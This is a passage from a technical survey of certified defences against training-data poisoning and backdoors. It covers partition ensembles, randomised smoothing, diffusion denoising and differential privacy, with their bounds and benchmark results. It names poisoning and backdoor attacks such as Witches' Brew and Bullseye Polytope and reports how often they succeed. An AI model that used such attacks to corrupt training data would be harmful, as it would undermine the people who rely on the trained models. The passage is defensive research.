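| DPA | 50 | 50 | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation | 50 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| DPA with ROE | 50 | 50 | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation with ROE | 50 | 1,600 | 52.55% | 21.97% |
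| DPA | 250 | 250 | 44.31% | 34.01% |
| Finite Aggregation | 250 | 4,000 | 46.52% | 37.56% |
| DPA with ROE | 250 | 250 | 46.14% | 37.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with ROE | 250 | 4,000 | 48.33% | 40.71% |

Each refinement adds about half a percentage point to four points to DPA, and the two together add as much as 6.7 points. The choice of k matters more at larger budgets, since going from 50 to 250 partitions adds almost 15 points at 20 changes. The second round takes much less computation than Finite Aggregation because it needs no new models. With k = 250, training on a single graphics processor took about three hours for DPA with ROE and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation.

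A second round can slightly reduce accuracy when there is little or no poison, because it gives a vote to models that misclassified the input. On traffic signs with 100 partitions, for example, certified accuracy at five changes fell from 46.16% to 46.09%.

*Run-Off Election* also reports much larger gains, up to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, for a version that trains several networks on each partition and averages their scores. Most of this gain comes from the averaging. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, averaging 32 networks certified 60.89% of images against ten changes, and the second round raised this to 61.51%. With 16 networks, the figure was only 50.94%. On traffic signs, going from 16 to 32 networks changed the result by less than one percentage point, so the jump on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other datasets.

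### One poisoned dataset against every test input

All these figures are pointwise, meaning that the attacker may use a different poisoned dataset for each test input. A collective certificate assumes one poisoned dataset for the whole batch. Chen and colleagues compute it with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 if not, and the variables may add up to at most the poisoning budget. The attacker is assumed to control every model trained on a changed example. For each test input, the program counts all of those models' votes for the rival, whichever class they originally chose. It searches for the choice of examples that overturns the most predictions. The result is exact if nothing is known about the ensemble except its votes and which examples each model used.

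On Electricity, a dataset with two classes, the program found the exact answer within about 100 seconds. With 20 partitions and a budget of two, pointwise certificates left 262 of 10,000 predictions open to attack, and the collective certificate reduced this to 179.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the solver couldn't finish in the allowed two seconds per test image, so it returned a valid but looser bound. With 50 partitions and a budget of ten, pointwise certificates guaranteed 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000, and this looser bound guaranteed 4,848. Splitting the test images into small groups and adding up the worst case for each raised the guarantee to 5,113, because the solver got much closer to the exact answer on the smaller problems.

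The improvement of about four percentage points is similar to what Finite Aggregation achieves at this budget with 32 times as many models. But a collective certificate is a weaker guarantee because it doesn't identify which predictions will stay the same, so the contractor's rival still can't be sure that the filter will let its bid through.

### Hash bagging

Chen and colleagues' program can also certify ordinary bagging with a fixed set of random subsamples, but this form of bagging has a weakness. If 50 subsamples each contain 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an image appears in one of them on average, but some appear in several by chance, and an attacker can choose to change those. Once the changed images affect more than half of the models, the certificate can't guarantee any prediction. In their test, this happened at a budget of five. At the same budget, an ensemble that assigned images with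 a hash function had pointwise certificates for 5,864 correct predictions.

Their alternative, hash bagging, limits how many models any example can reach and still lets the trainer choose the number and size of the subsets. Suppose the trainer wants 120 models trained on about 1,000 images each. One hash function divides the 50,000 images into 50 subsets, a second divides them into another 50, and a third provides the last 20. An inserted image lands in at most one subset per hash function, so it affects at most three of the 120 models.

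When a single hash function provides all the subsets, hash bagging is the same as DPA. Adding more hash functions doesn't make the ensemble more robust by itself, because a poisoned example that reaches two models out of 100 does as much damage as one that reaches one out of 50. Chen and colleagues found that robustness peaked when the subsets together were exactly as large as the training set, which is the DPA case. Hash bagging is therefore a large improvement for trainers who already use bagging, but it offers little to those who use DPA.

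### Measuring how many flips each model can take

The methods described so far assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a base model's output. With ten partitions of CIFAR-10, each model learns from 5,000 labels, yet the black-box bound can never certify more than five label flips. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* introduced EnsembleCert in April 2026 to avoid this assumption. EnsembleCert starts with a white-box analysis of how each base model trains, which gives the smallest number of flips in that model's partition that would make it output each label.

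Suppose five models choose between two labels, four vote "legitimate" and one votes "spam", and ties go to "legitimate". The attacker has to turn two models, so the black-box radius is one flip. If the analysis shows that the four "legitimate" models would take 3, 5, 8 and 9 flips to turn, the attacker needs at least 3 + 5 = 8 flips, so the radius is 7.

With more labels, the attacker can also weaken the winner by pushing models towards a third label. For a given rival, each model that voted for the winner then gives the attacker three options:

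- Leave the model alone, which costs nothing and gains nothing.
- Push it to whichever other label takes the fewest flips, which reduces the winner's lead over the rival by one.
- Push it to the rival, which reduces the lead by two.

A model that voted for a third label can keep its vote or switch to the rival, and switching reduces the lead by one. The attacker picks one option for each model to overcome the lead with as few flips as possible, which is a form of the knapsack problem.

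To win, the rival has to overtake every other label, not only the original winner. EnsembleCert can ignore the other labels because of a theorem showing that this doesn't change the minimum number of flips over all rivals. If flips meant to promote the rival put a third label on top instead, the same flips are enough to elect that third label.

Without this simplification, a direct search could take time exponential in the number of partitions multiplied by the number of labels. The knapsack version takes time proportional to the number of labels times the square of the number of partitions. In tests on CIFAR-10, certifying one image took about five seconds with 50 partitions and just under two minutes with 500.

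On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips with ten partitions and 173 with 1,000. The paper's headline figure of up to 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the partitions comes from this comparison. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. With 1,000 or more partitions, each model has so few labels that a single flip often does capture it, and the new certificate is no better than the black-box one.

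These medians count only the images that the ensemble classifies correctly, so they are slightly higher than medians over all test images would be. EnsembleCert shows that a few partitions can beat many when the base models are of the same kind, but even its median of 219 flips is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions and a different kind of base model.

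The advantage of few partitions also depends on how the base models are trained. The figure of 219 flips came from models trained with strong regularisation, a penalty that makes a model less sensitive to individual labels. With weak regularisation, a few flips could change the prediction of even a model trained on a large partition, and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions.

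The result applies only to label flips and very wide networks. The calculation treats each network as infinitely wide so that its training can be analysed exactly. A real network's outputs approach those of the infinite one as its width grows, but the certificate isn't exact for any finite width. As with SS-DPA, the unlabelled images must also be trustworthy.

The knapsack step would work with any valid count of how much poison each model can withstand. In a small test on CIFAR-10 with finite linear models and looser counts, it still certified much more than the black-box bound. The step could in principle cover altered inputs too, but nobody yet has an efficient way to produce the counts for them.

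The same analysis can certify a single network trained on all the data, and in several of the tests this network did better than an ensemble of such networks. When telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the single network still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble, with ten partitions, had none. On CIFAR-10, a single network kept some certified accuracy up to about 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas an ensemble of 1,000 models with a black-box certificate can never be certified against more than 500 flips.

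## What does adding noise to the training data guarantee?

In randomised smoothing, the trainer adds so much random noise to the data that a small change by an attacker makes little difference to the overall vote of an ensemble of models. Every model can train on the poisoned data, whereas splitting the data keeps a poisoned example away from most of the models.

### Voting under random noise

Researchers first used randomised smoothing to protect trained classifiers from altered inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, such as one that recognises animals in photographs. They make many copies of a photograph and shift every pixel in each copy by a random amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label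 becomes the output.

Suppose 99% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", and an attacker then alters the photograph slightly. Noisy copies of the altered photograph cover almost the same range of images as before, so the share of "cat" votes can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues measure the alteration by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. With two labels and a majority share of p, they prove that the output stays the same for any alteration with a norm below

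R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. A change of norm 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by eight of the 255 brightness levels each.

The proof uses the classifier that would lose the most votes. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change, with exactly a share p of the original noisy copies on the "cat" side. Moving the photograph a distance d towards the boundary leaves a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) on that side. This share is more than half whenever d is less than R. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes, so the theorem holds however the classifier works. Cohen and colleagues could therefore apply it to large networks, and certified 49% accuracy on full-resolution ImageNet photographs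 against changes of norm 0.5.

Adding noise to test inputs doesn't protect against poisoning. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack on the training data that greatly reduces the radii this method can certify. Rosenfeld and colleagues add the noise to the training data instead. The theory of smoothing applies to any function with two possible outputs, so they apply it to f(D, x), which trains a model on the dataset D and predicts a label for x. The smoothed prediction is the label f returns most often over all possible noise added to D.

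### How many label flips the vote can withstand

When the attacker can only flip labels, the trainer adds noise by flipping each label independently with probability q < 1/2. Let p be the share of the vote that the winning label gets when the trainer starts from the observed dataset D. The certificate must show that this label would still win if the trainer had started from a dataset U that differs from D in r labels.

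Rosenfeld and colleagues compare the two noisy datasets using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily someone could tell two random sources apart from their output. Take an email that is labelled spam in D and legitimate in U. After the noise, it is labelled spam with probability 1 − q if the trainer started from D, and with probability q if the trainer started from U. The divergence between these two cases is

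(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q) + q ln(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

Labels that are the same in D and U contribute nothing. The trainer flips each label independently, so the contributions of the r labels that differ add up to r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

To overturn the prediction, the winning label's share has to fall from p to one half. The divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability p is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). Training and predicting can't make the two sources easier to tell apart than the noisy labels already were, so the vote can't fall below one half unless the r labels contribute more divergence than this. The prediction is therefore safe if

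r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

For example, with p = 0.99, overturning the vote takes a divergence of about 1.61. At q = 0.1, each flipped label contributes 1.76, so the formula can't certify even one flip. At q = 0.4, each contributes only 0.081, so the formula certifies 19 flips. If the extra noise lowers p to 0.9, the formula certifies only six flips at q = 0.4.

An exact calculation of the worst case certifies about twice as many flips as this formula for the same p, but it can take a lot of computation.

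Adding noise makes the model learn from wrong labels. At q = 0.4, two labels in five are wrong on average, which lowers both accuracy and the winning label's share. The table shows certified accuracy for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images.

| Noise level q | 1 flip | 100 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.99% | 89.18% | 57.26% | 40.89% |
| 0.4 | 86.59% | 82.48% | 62.83% | 50.72% |
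| 0.45 | 78.55% | 75.40% | 65.56% | 59.50% |
| 0.475 | 72.94% | 71.18% | 66.74% | 63.78% |

Light noise works best against small attacks and heavy noise against large ones. At 2,000 flips, even the best result is only about 14 points better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. But an ordinary network does much worse under attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues used simple attacks to cut one network's accuracy to 15% with 1,000 flips and to below 1% with 2,000.

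### Replacing sampling with a formula

The obvious way to estimate p is to train thousands of models on different noisy labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear classifier. They convert each input into a list of features and fit a linear function to the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by minimising the total squared error. The output for a new input x is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

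α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

and the classifier predicts 1 if the sum is at least one half. The weights depend on the features of x and of the training inputs, but not on the labels. The trainer can therefore calculate them once, and random flips only change which weights count towards the sum.

By the Chernoff inequality, the probability that the sum S is at most one half is no more than e^(t/2) times the average of e^(−tS), for any positive t. Because the flips are independent, this average is a product of n simple terms, and a standard numerical method finds the t that gives the lowest limit. Subtracting that limit from 1 gives a guaranteed minimum for p. The calculation uses no randomness, so the certificate is deterministic.

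The formula also makes very light noise usable. Rosenfeld and colleagues got their best results on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, with q = 0.0001. At that level, about 84% of the noisy datasets have no flipped labels. Certifying 23 flips requires the losing label's share of the vote to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which no realistic amount of sampling could establish. If a trainer sampled 10,000 models and all of them agreed, the formula would certify 36 flips at q = 0.4 with 99.9% confidence, but none at q = 0.0001.

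The certificate holds even if the features are poor or a linear function can't separate the classes, though poor features make the radius smaller. But the features must not depend on labels the attacker can flip, because a flip would then change the weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use networks trained on other images, or methods that learn from the inputs alone. As with SS-DPA, the inputs must be trustworthy.

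Their experiments don't quite meet this condition. They add a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the classifier less sensitive to individual labels, but they set its strength partly by how well a first fit matches the observed labels, so flipping a label can change the weights slightly. The proof holds exactly only if the trainer chooses the penalty without using those labels.

### Dogs, fish and handwritten digits

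On Dogfish, attacks that flipped at most 23 training labels could change an ordinary model's prediction on more than 99% of the test photographs. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips and 51.7% at 100 flips, which is over 5% of the training labels. Its features came from a network trained on ImageNet without any dog or fish photographs.

Results on film reviews were weaker. With 25,000 training reviews and q = 0.1, certified accuracy fell from 75.9% at one label flip to 47.9% at 100. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noisy features, since most words in a review are weak evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film.

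They also attacked their own classifier to see how much the certificates understate its robustness. On the 1s and 7s, its accuracy under attack was less than ten percentage points above the certified figure, and the gap was smaller with less noise. A tighter proof could therefore improve these certificates only modestly.

Partitioning soon did much better on the same task. Levine and Feizi certified 95.5% accuracy on the 1s and 7s against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total. They first sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters, so they needed the labels only to tell which cluster was which digit. This depends on the two digits forming distinct clusters, so the result doesn't show how the methods compare in general. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is fairer because both teams used SimCLR features, and there the median for partitioning was still more than twice as high.

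One likely reason is that hiding data does less harm than randomising it. Random flips leave the learner with a mixture of right and wrong labels it cannot distinguish, whereas a partition contains fewer labels but none that the trainer has corrupted. Levine and Feizi had seen the same effect with altered test inputs. On ImageNet, randomising pixels certified the median image against one changed pixel, while hiding pixels certified it against 16.

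### Noise on the training images

The proof for Rosenfeld and colleagues' label-flip defence keeps the weights α fixed, so it does not cover clean-label attacks, which alter training images and therefore change the weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the defence covers these attacks too, on the grounds that altering an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label. But a certificate for altered images needs noise on the images themselves.

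Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to every training image, train a model on the result and repeat this many times. Let δᵢ be the attacker's change to image i, and let p₁ and p₂ be the vote shares of the top two labels. The prediction stays the same if

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

This guarantee applies Cohen and colleagues' theorem to the entire training set instead of a single image. If the attacker changes r images by equal amounts, the guarantee holds only when the norm of each change is less than the certified radius divided by √r. It also requires that the labels stay fixed and that the attacker doesn't insert or delete images. Weber and colleagues designed the method to defend against backdoors, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends this line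 of work to joint certificates for noise at training and test time.

Models trained on noisy images often perform badly on clean ones. Weber and colleagues therefore give each model its own fixed noise pattern, derived from a hash of the trained model, and add it to every test image. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

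### Removing the noise before training

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, address the same problem by adding noise to the training images and then cleaning them with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. The theorem holds whatever the trainer does with the data after adding the noise, so it still applies as long as the diffusion model wasn't trained on the poisoned images.

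Hong and colleagues consider an attacker who makes small clean-label changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. The trainer adds noise to the whole training set, removes it with a diffusion model, trains a classifier and repeats the process. To compute the certificates on CIFAR-10, they trained 10,000 models at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one A100 graphics processor. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% with the least noise to 58% with the most.

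They also tested known attacks that altered up to 500 of the 50,000 training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The Bullseye Polytope attack targets developers who adapt an existing network to new data. When the attacker knew the network, this attack succeeded every time without a defence and never with noise at σ = 0.1. The defence lowered accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.3%.

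Defending a network trained from scratch lowered accuracy more. Without a defence, the Witches' Brew attack succeeded 65% of the time and accuracy was 92.3%. Noise with σ = 0.1 cut the attack's success rate to 9% and accuracy to 86.5%, and σ = 0.25 cut them to 3% and 71.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, σ = 0.1 didn't stop the Bullseye Polytope attack at all.

These tests show that denoising stops many known attacks with little extra computation, since a trainer can denoise the data once and train a single model. The tests didn't use the vote of thousands of models that the certificate requires, and they don't extend the guarantee to attacks of this size.

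Hong and colleagues also recover some of the lost accuracy by changing how training starts. They write that this leaves the guarantee intact, which is true when the model starts from a network trained on other, trustworthy data. But one of their methods first trains for a few rounds on the tampered images without noise, so the poison can influence the model directly and the smoothing theorem no longer applies.

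### One budget for every pixel in the dataset

The certificates for altered images are weak because a single norm has to cover the changes to every pixel in the training set. With 10,000 models and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that sampling can certify is about 3.2σ, even if every model agrees. At σ = 0.25, this means the combined changes to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images can have a norm of at most about 0.8.

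A single image altered by 16 brightness levels at every pixel already has a norm of 3.48. If an attacker alters 500 images equally, each change must have a norm below about 0.036 for the guarantee to hold. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in an image, that is about a sixth of one brightness level per value, or roughly a hundredth of what the attacks in Hong and colleagues' tests could use.

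More noise would increase the radius but make the images harder to learn from. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution photograph stays recognisable under more noise than a small one, so the radius for one photograph can grow with its number of pixels. Adding photographs to a training set doesn't make any of them recognisable under more noise.

Levine and Feizi make the same criticism of Weber and colleagues' method, reporting that its largest certificate for the 1s and 7s was equivalent to changing two pixels in a training set of 13,007 images, or about 10 million pixels. Partitioning is much stronger against large changes to a few images, since its median certificate on CIFAR-10 holds even if an attacker replaces four images entirely. A norm budget covers tiny changes to every image at once, which partitioning can't, but at σ = 0.25 those changes would be far too small to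 see.

Guarantees that count changed pixels instead of using a norm have also been weak. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) randomly changed the pixels and labels of 100 training images of 1s and 7s, and the pixels of each test image. With 10,000 models, they certified 36% of test images against a total of two changed pixels or labels. A classifier that always guessed the same digit would do better, because it would be right about half the time and no attack could change its answer.

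Hong and colleagues acknowledge "an extremely large gap" between what they can certify and what attacks achieve. Known attacks often fail even at sizes the certificate does not cover. They suggest that attackers may not yet be using all the power the threat model gives them, or that a more careful proof might certify more.

### What sampling adds

A certificate based on sampling may be false. Cohen and colleagues limit the chance of this to α, usually 0.1%, for each input, so 10,000 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Wang, Cao and colleagues divide α equally among the test images so that, with 99.9% confidence, all the certificates are correct. This makes each certificate slightly harder to obtain.

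Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all N sampled models agree, the trainer can conclude only that p is at least α^(1/N), so the radius is at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). With α = 0.1%, increasing the number of models from 1,000 to 10,000 raises this limit only from about 2.5σ to 3.2σ. Cohen and colleagues estimate that reaching 4σ takes around 100,000 samples, which took them 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph when they added noise to the test image. When the noise is added to the training data instead, each sample requires training a new model. At Hong and colleagues' 15 seconds per model, 100,000 samples would take more than 17 days on one processor, although the same models can then certify every test image.

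Some simple classifiers can be certified without sampling. Weber and colleagues do this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. Their method calculates the vote shares under Gaussian noise exactly, so there is no chance of a false certificate. But these classifiers were much less accurate than neural networks on images, reaching only 18.8% on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

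## What does differential privacy guarantee against poisoning?

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the training data. A trainer can instead add noise during training, so that the model depends little on any one example. Researchers developed such methods to protect privacy. A hospital, for instance, might want to publish a model trained on patients' records without revealing whether a particular patient is among them. Differential privacy is the standard definition of this protection. It also limits poisoning, because a malicious record, like any other single record, has little effect on the model.

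### The definition

Let M be a learner that uses randomness, and M(D) the model it produces from the dataset D. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and U that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(U) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 2.72 for ε = 1 and 1.11 for ε = 0.1. A positive δ allows a small extra change in probability. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

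Suppose training on clean mail has a 1% chance of producing a spam filter that blocks the rival's bid. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one malicious email can raise that chance to at most 1.11%. This bound holds whatever the email contains, even an entire dictionary, because the inequality holds for every pair of datasets that differ in one record.

A common way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a private version of gradient descent. At each step, the trainer picks a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction and size of the adjustment that would make the model fit that example better. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient larger than a set limit and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. A poisoned example can therefore change the model only by a limited amount at each step, and the noise masks most of that change.

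Differential privacy's guarantee against poisoning assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) allows the attacker to know the training data, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the values drawn. A private learner loses this guarantee if the attacker knows its random seed, unlike DPA, whose guarantee still holds.

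### Several poisoned records

Group privacy extends the definition to k poisoned records by applying it k times, changing one record each time. With δ = 0, each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, ten malicious emails can raise the 1% chance of blocking the bid to at most about 2.7%.

With a positive δ, each step also multiplies the allowance left over from earlier steps. The total allowance for k records is

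δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the allowance is about 0.13 for ten records. For 13 records it exceeds 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing. Lowering ε to 0.1 reduces the allowance for ten records to 0.00016.

Ma and colleagues use group privacy to limit how far an attacker can push an average. Let C be a non-negative quantity that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the model's accuracy, and let J(D) be its average over the training randomness. This average equals the area under the curve that gives the probability of C exceeding each value a. Poisoning k records can divide each of those probabilities by at most e^(kε), so it can't divide the area by more than that either:

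J(U) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D).

An attacker must therefore change at least seven records to halve the expected accuracy at ε = 0.1. By the same argument, k poisoned records can multiply the expected error by at most e^(kε). This bound is more useful for an accurate model, because a small error stays fairly small when multiplied by this factor.

A positive δ weakens these bounds and requires C to have a known maximum. Enough poisoned records can then reduce the guaranteed minimum to zero, which never happens when δ = 0. The bounds also depend on the performance of a model trained on the clean set, which a trainer with poisoned data can't measure.

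### Certifying one prediction

Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derive a pointwise certificate that the trainer can calculate from the observed set. Let pA and pB be the average scores that models trained on the observed set give to the top two labels for an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 0, changing k records leaves the first score at no less than e^(−kε)pA and the second at no more than e^(kε)pB. The top label stays ahead if the lower limit on its score exceeds the upper limit on its rival's, which gives

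k < ln(pA/pB)/(2ε).

With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this certifies one record at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1.

If there are only two labels, their scores add up to 1, so the prediction stays the same as long as the rival's score is below one half. At ε = 0.1, 16 changes can raise the rival's score from 0.1 to at most 0.495, so the true certificate is at least 16. The general formula gives only 10 because it combines the worst value of each score, even when the two can't occur together.

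With a positive δ, the condition becomes

k < (1/(2ε)) ln[(pA(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(pB(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

A nonzero δ caps the certified radius, which would otherwise grow without limit as the rival label's score approaches zero. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the radius is at most 46 records, even if every model gives the top label a score of 1.

The trainer has to estimate the average scores by training many models, and Xie and colleagues train 1,000. To be 99% confident in each estimate, they have to lower pA and raise pB by about 0.048, which limits the radius at ε = 0.1 to 14 records even with δ = 0 and perfect agreement. Most of their published results leave out this correction, so those results are estimates of what the theorem would certify.

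### One trained model or the average of many

The certificate applies to the average of many trained models, so a single model may give a different answer. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a filter that lets a certain email through and 10% produce one that blocks it. Ten poisoned emails at ε = 0.1 could raise the share that block it to 27%. The certificate would still hold because most filters would let the email through, but a company that trains only one filter could get one that blocks it. To get the certified prediction, the company would have to train many filters and average their scores.

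A company with a single filter still has a guarantee about probabilities. If it can accept a 27% chance of the wrong verdict, it needs the other filters only to estimate the original 10%.

### Malicious users and malicious examples

Xie and colleagues study federated learning, in which many users, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the users. Each user trains it further on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. The certificates for partitioned data don't apply here, because one user's poison enters the shared model and then affects the changes other users send back.

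A trainer can choose what counts as a record. In user-level privacy, a record is everything that one user contributes. The server shrinks any user's update that is too large and adds noise to the sum. The guarantee holds whatever malicious users send, even an update multiplied by 50, because the server will shrink it. In example-level privacy, a record is a single training example, and each user runs DP-SGD on their own device. The guarantee then allows malicious users to poison their data but assumes that they run the training software unmodified.

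On the task of telling handwritten 0s from 1s, with 200 users and user-level privacy at ε ≈ 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, the model was 97% accurate and the certificates covered up to about four malicious users. At that δ, the formula can't certify robustness against more than four malicious users, however high the models' confidence is.

At ε ≈ 0.4, user-level privacy certified robustness against poisoning by up to about five users. By Xie and colleagues' count, those users could hold roughly 1,250 poisoned examples. Example-level privacy at a similar ε certified robustness against about 12 poisoned examples, though the comparison is rough because the example-level tests had only ten users. User-level privacy is much stronger when a few users supply all the poison, but it can be weaker when the poison is spread out. For example, a certificate for five users doesn't cover 12 users who each supply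 one poisoned example.

Lowering ε reduces each record's influence, but the extra noise also makes the model less confident and brings pA and pB closer together, so an intermediate value works best. Against two malicious users, certified accuracy was highest at an ε of about 0.63 on the digits, 0.24 on photographs of aeroplanes and birds, and 0.22 on tweet sentiment. When data differed more between users, the model was less accurate and the certificates covered fewer malicious users.

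Training 1,000 models on the same data also weakens privacy. Under the standard rule for repeated use, the total ε can be 1,000 times that of one model. The poisoning certificate still holds because it requires only that each training run be private on its own. But a company that promised its users strong privacy can't freely train more models to improve its estimates.

### Private decision trees

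A decision tree labels an input by applying a short series of tests, such as whether an email contains more than three links. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) introduces PrivaTree, a private method for building these trees. PrivaTree divides each numerical feature into ten bins of equal width, which limits the number of possible tests. It then picks each test at random, strongly favoring those that separate the labels well, and picks the final labels in a similar way.

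They apply Ma and colleagues' bound to the trees' accuracy. The table shows the expected accuracy the bound guarantees after an attacker poisons a given share of the training set.

| Dataset | ε | No poison | 0.1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTelescope | 0.01 | 58.5% | 52.9% | 34.4% | 20.1% |
| MagicTelescope | 0.1 | 65.4% | 24.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| California | 0.01 | 53.3% | 45.4% | 23.5% | 10.2% |
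| California | 0.1 | 69.2% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Covertype | 0.01 | 72.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Covertype | 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Vos and colleagues tested PrivaTree on 16 numerical datasets, each with two labels in equal numbers. A classifier that ignores its training data and always gives the same answer is therefore guaranteed 50% accuracy on them. PrivaTree's guaranteed accuracy was higher than 50% on only three of the datasets when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, and on none when 0.5% was.

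Covertype has the weakest guarantees because it is so large. The bound depends on the number of poisoned records, and 0.1% of Covertype is about 450 records. But the noise added for privacy also has less effect on a large dataset. An ordinary tree scored 74.0% on Covertype, just over one percentage point more than the private tree at ε = 0.01, so a trainer could probably use a much smaller ε without losing much accuracy.

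Privacy reduces accuracy more on small datasets. On about 11,200 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, an ordinary tree was 99.6% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a private tree at ε = 0.1 and 77.7% at ε = 0.01. The bound on accuracy is much weaker here than the bound on error. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee stays above 50% for up to six poisoned images with the accuracy bound and up to 23 with the error bound. At ε = 0.01, these limits rise to 44 and 80.

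In practice, the private trees withstood far more poison than the theory guarantees. Vos and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that makes a tree classify a 0 as a 1. The attack worked almost every time on an ordinary tree with about 0.01% of the images poisoned, but less than 20% of the time on private trees, even with 1% poisoned. At 1%, the bound for ε = 0.01 allows a success rate of 67%. They also found that a DPA ensemble of 1,000 trees had strong guarantees, though it isn't private or easy to interpret.

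### Tighter accounting

A training run satisfies the definition of differential privacy for many pairs of ε and δ, and a curve called the privacy profile gives the smallest δ for each ε. A single pair is a crude summary of this curve, and later certificates use more of the information in it.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, analysed the random sampling and Gaussian noise in DP-SGD directly and reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* later found a mistake in their theorem covering multiple poisoned examples. DP-SGD limits how much each example can change the model, so r examples can change it r times as much. The theorem assumed that r examples together could change it only as much as one, so certificates based on the theorem can overstate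 the radius.

The 2026 paper corrects the theorem and gives a tighter method. The method computes the privacy profile numerically over all training steps and checks each mix of insertions and deletions separately. The paper also extends it to triggers by adding noise to test inputs. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method certified more predictions than the earlier analysis.

An approximation in the paper makes it possible to estimate the gain. Let γ be the chance that an example is in a given batch, T the number of steps, and σ the noise relative to the limit on each gradient. On average, R poisoned examples push the sum of the gradients by at most Rγ at each step. Because the noise is independent at every step, T steps reveal as much about the poison as one step with a push of Rγ√T. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise then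 gives

R < σΦ⁻¹(p)/(γ√T).

The CIFAR-10 models trained for eight passes through the data, or about 3,125 steps, with σ = 3 and batches of about 128 images. With p = 0.99, the formula certifies about 48 insertions and deletions. Xie and colleagues' formula uses a single (ε, δ) pair to summarise the same run. It certifies only about 15 with ε ≈ 0.15 and δ = 0.00001, and about 26 even with the best choice of pair.

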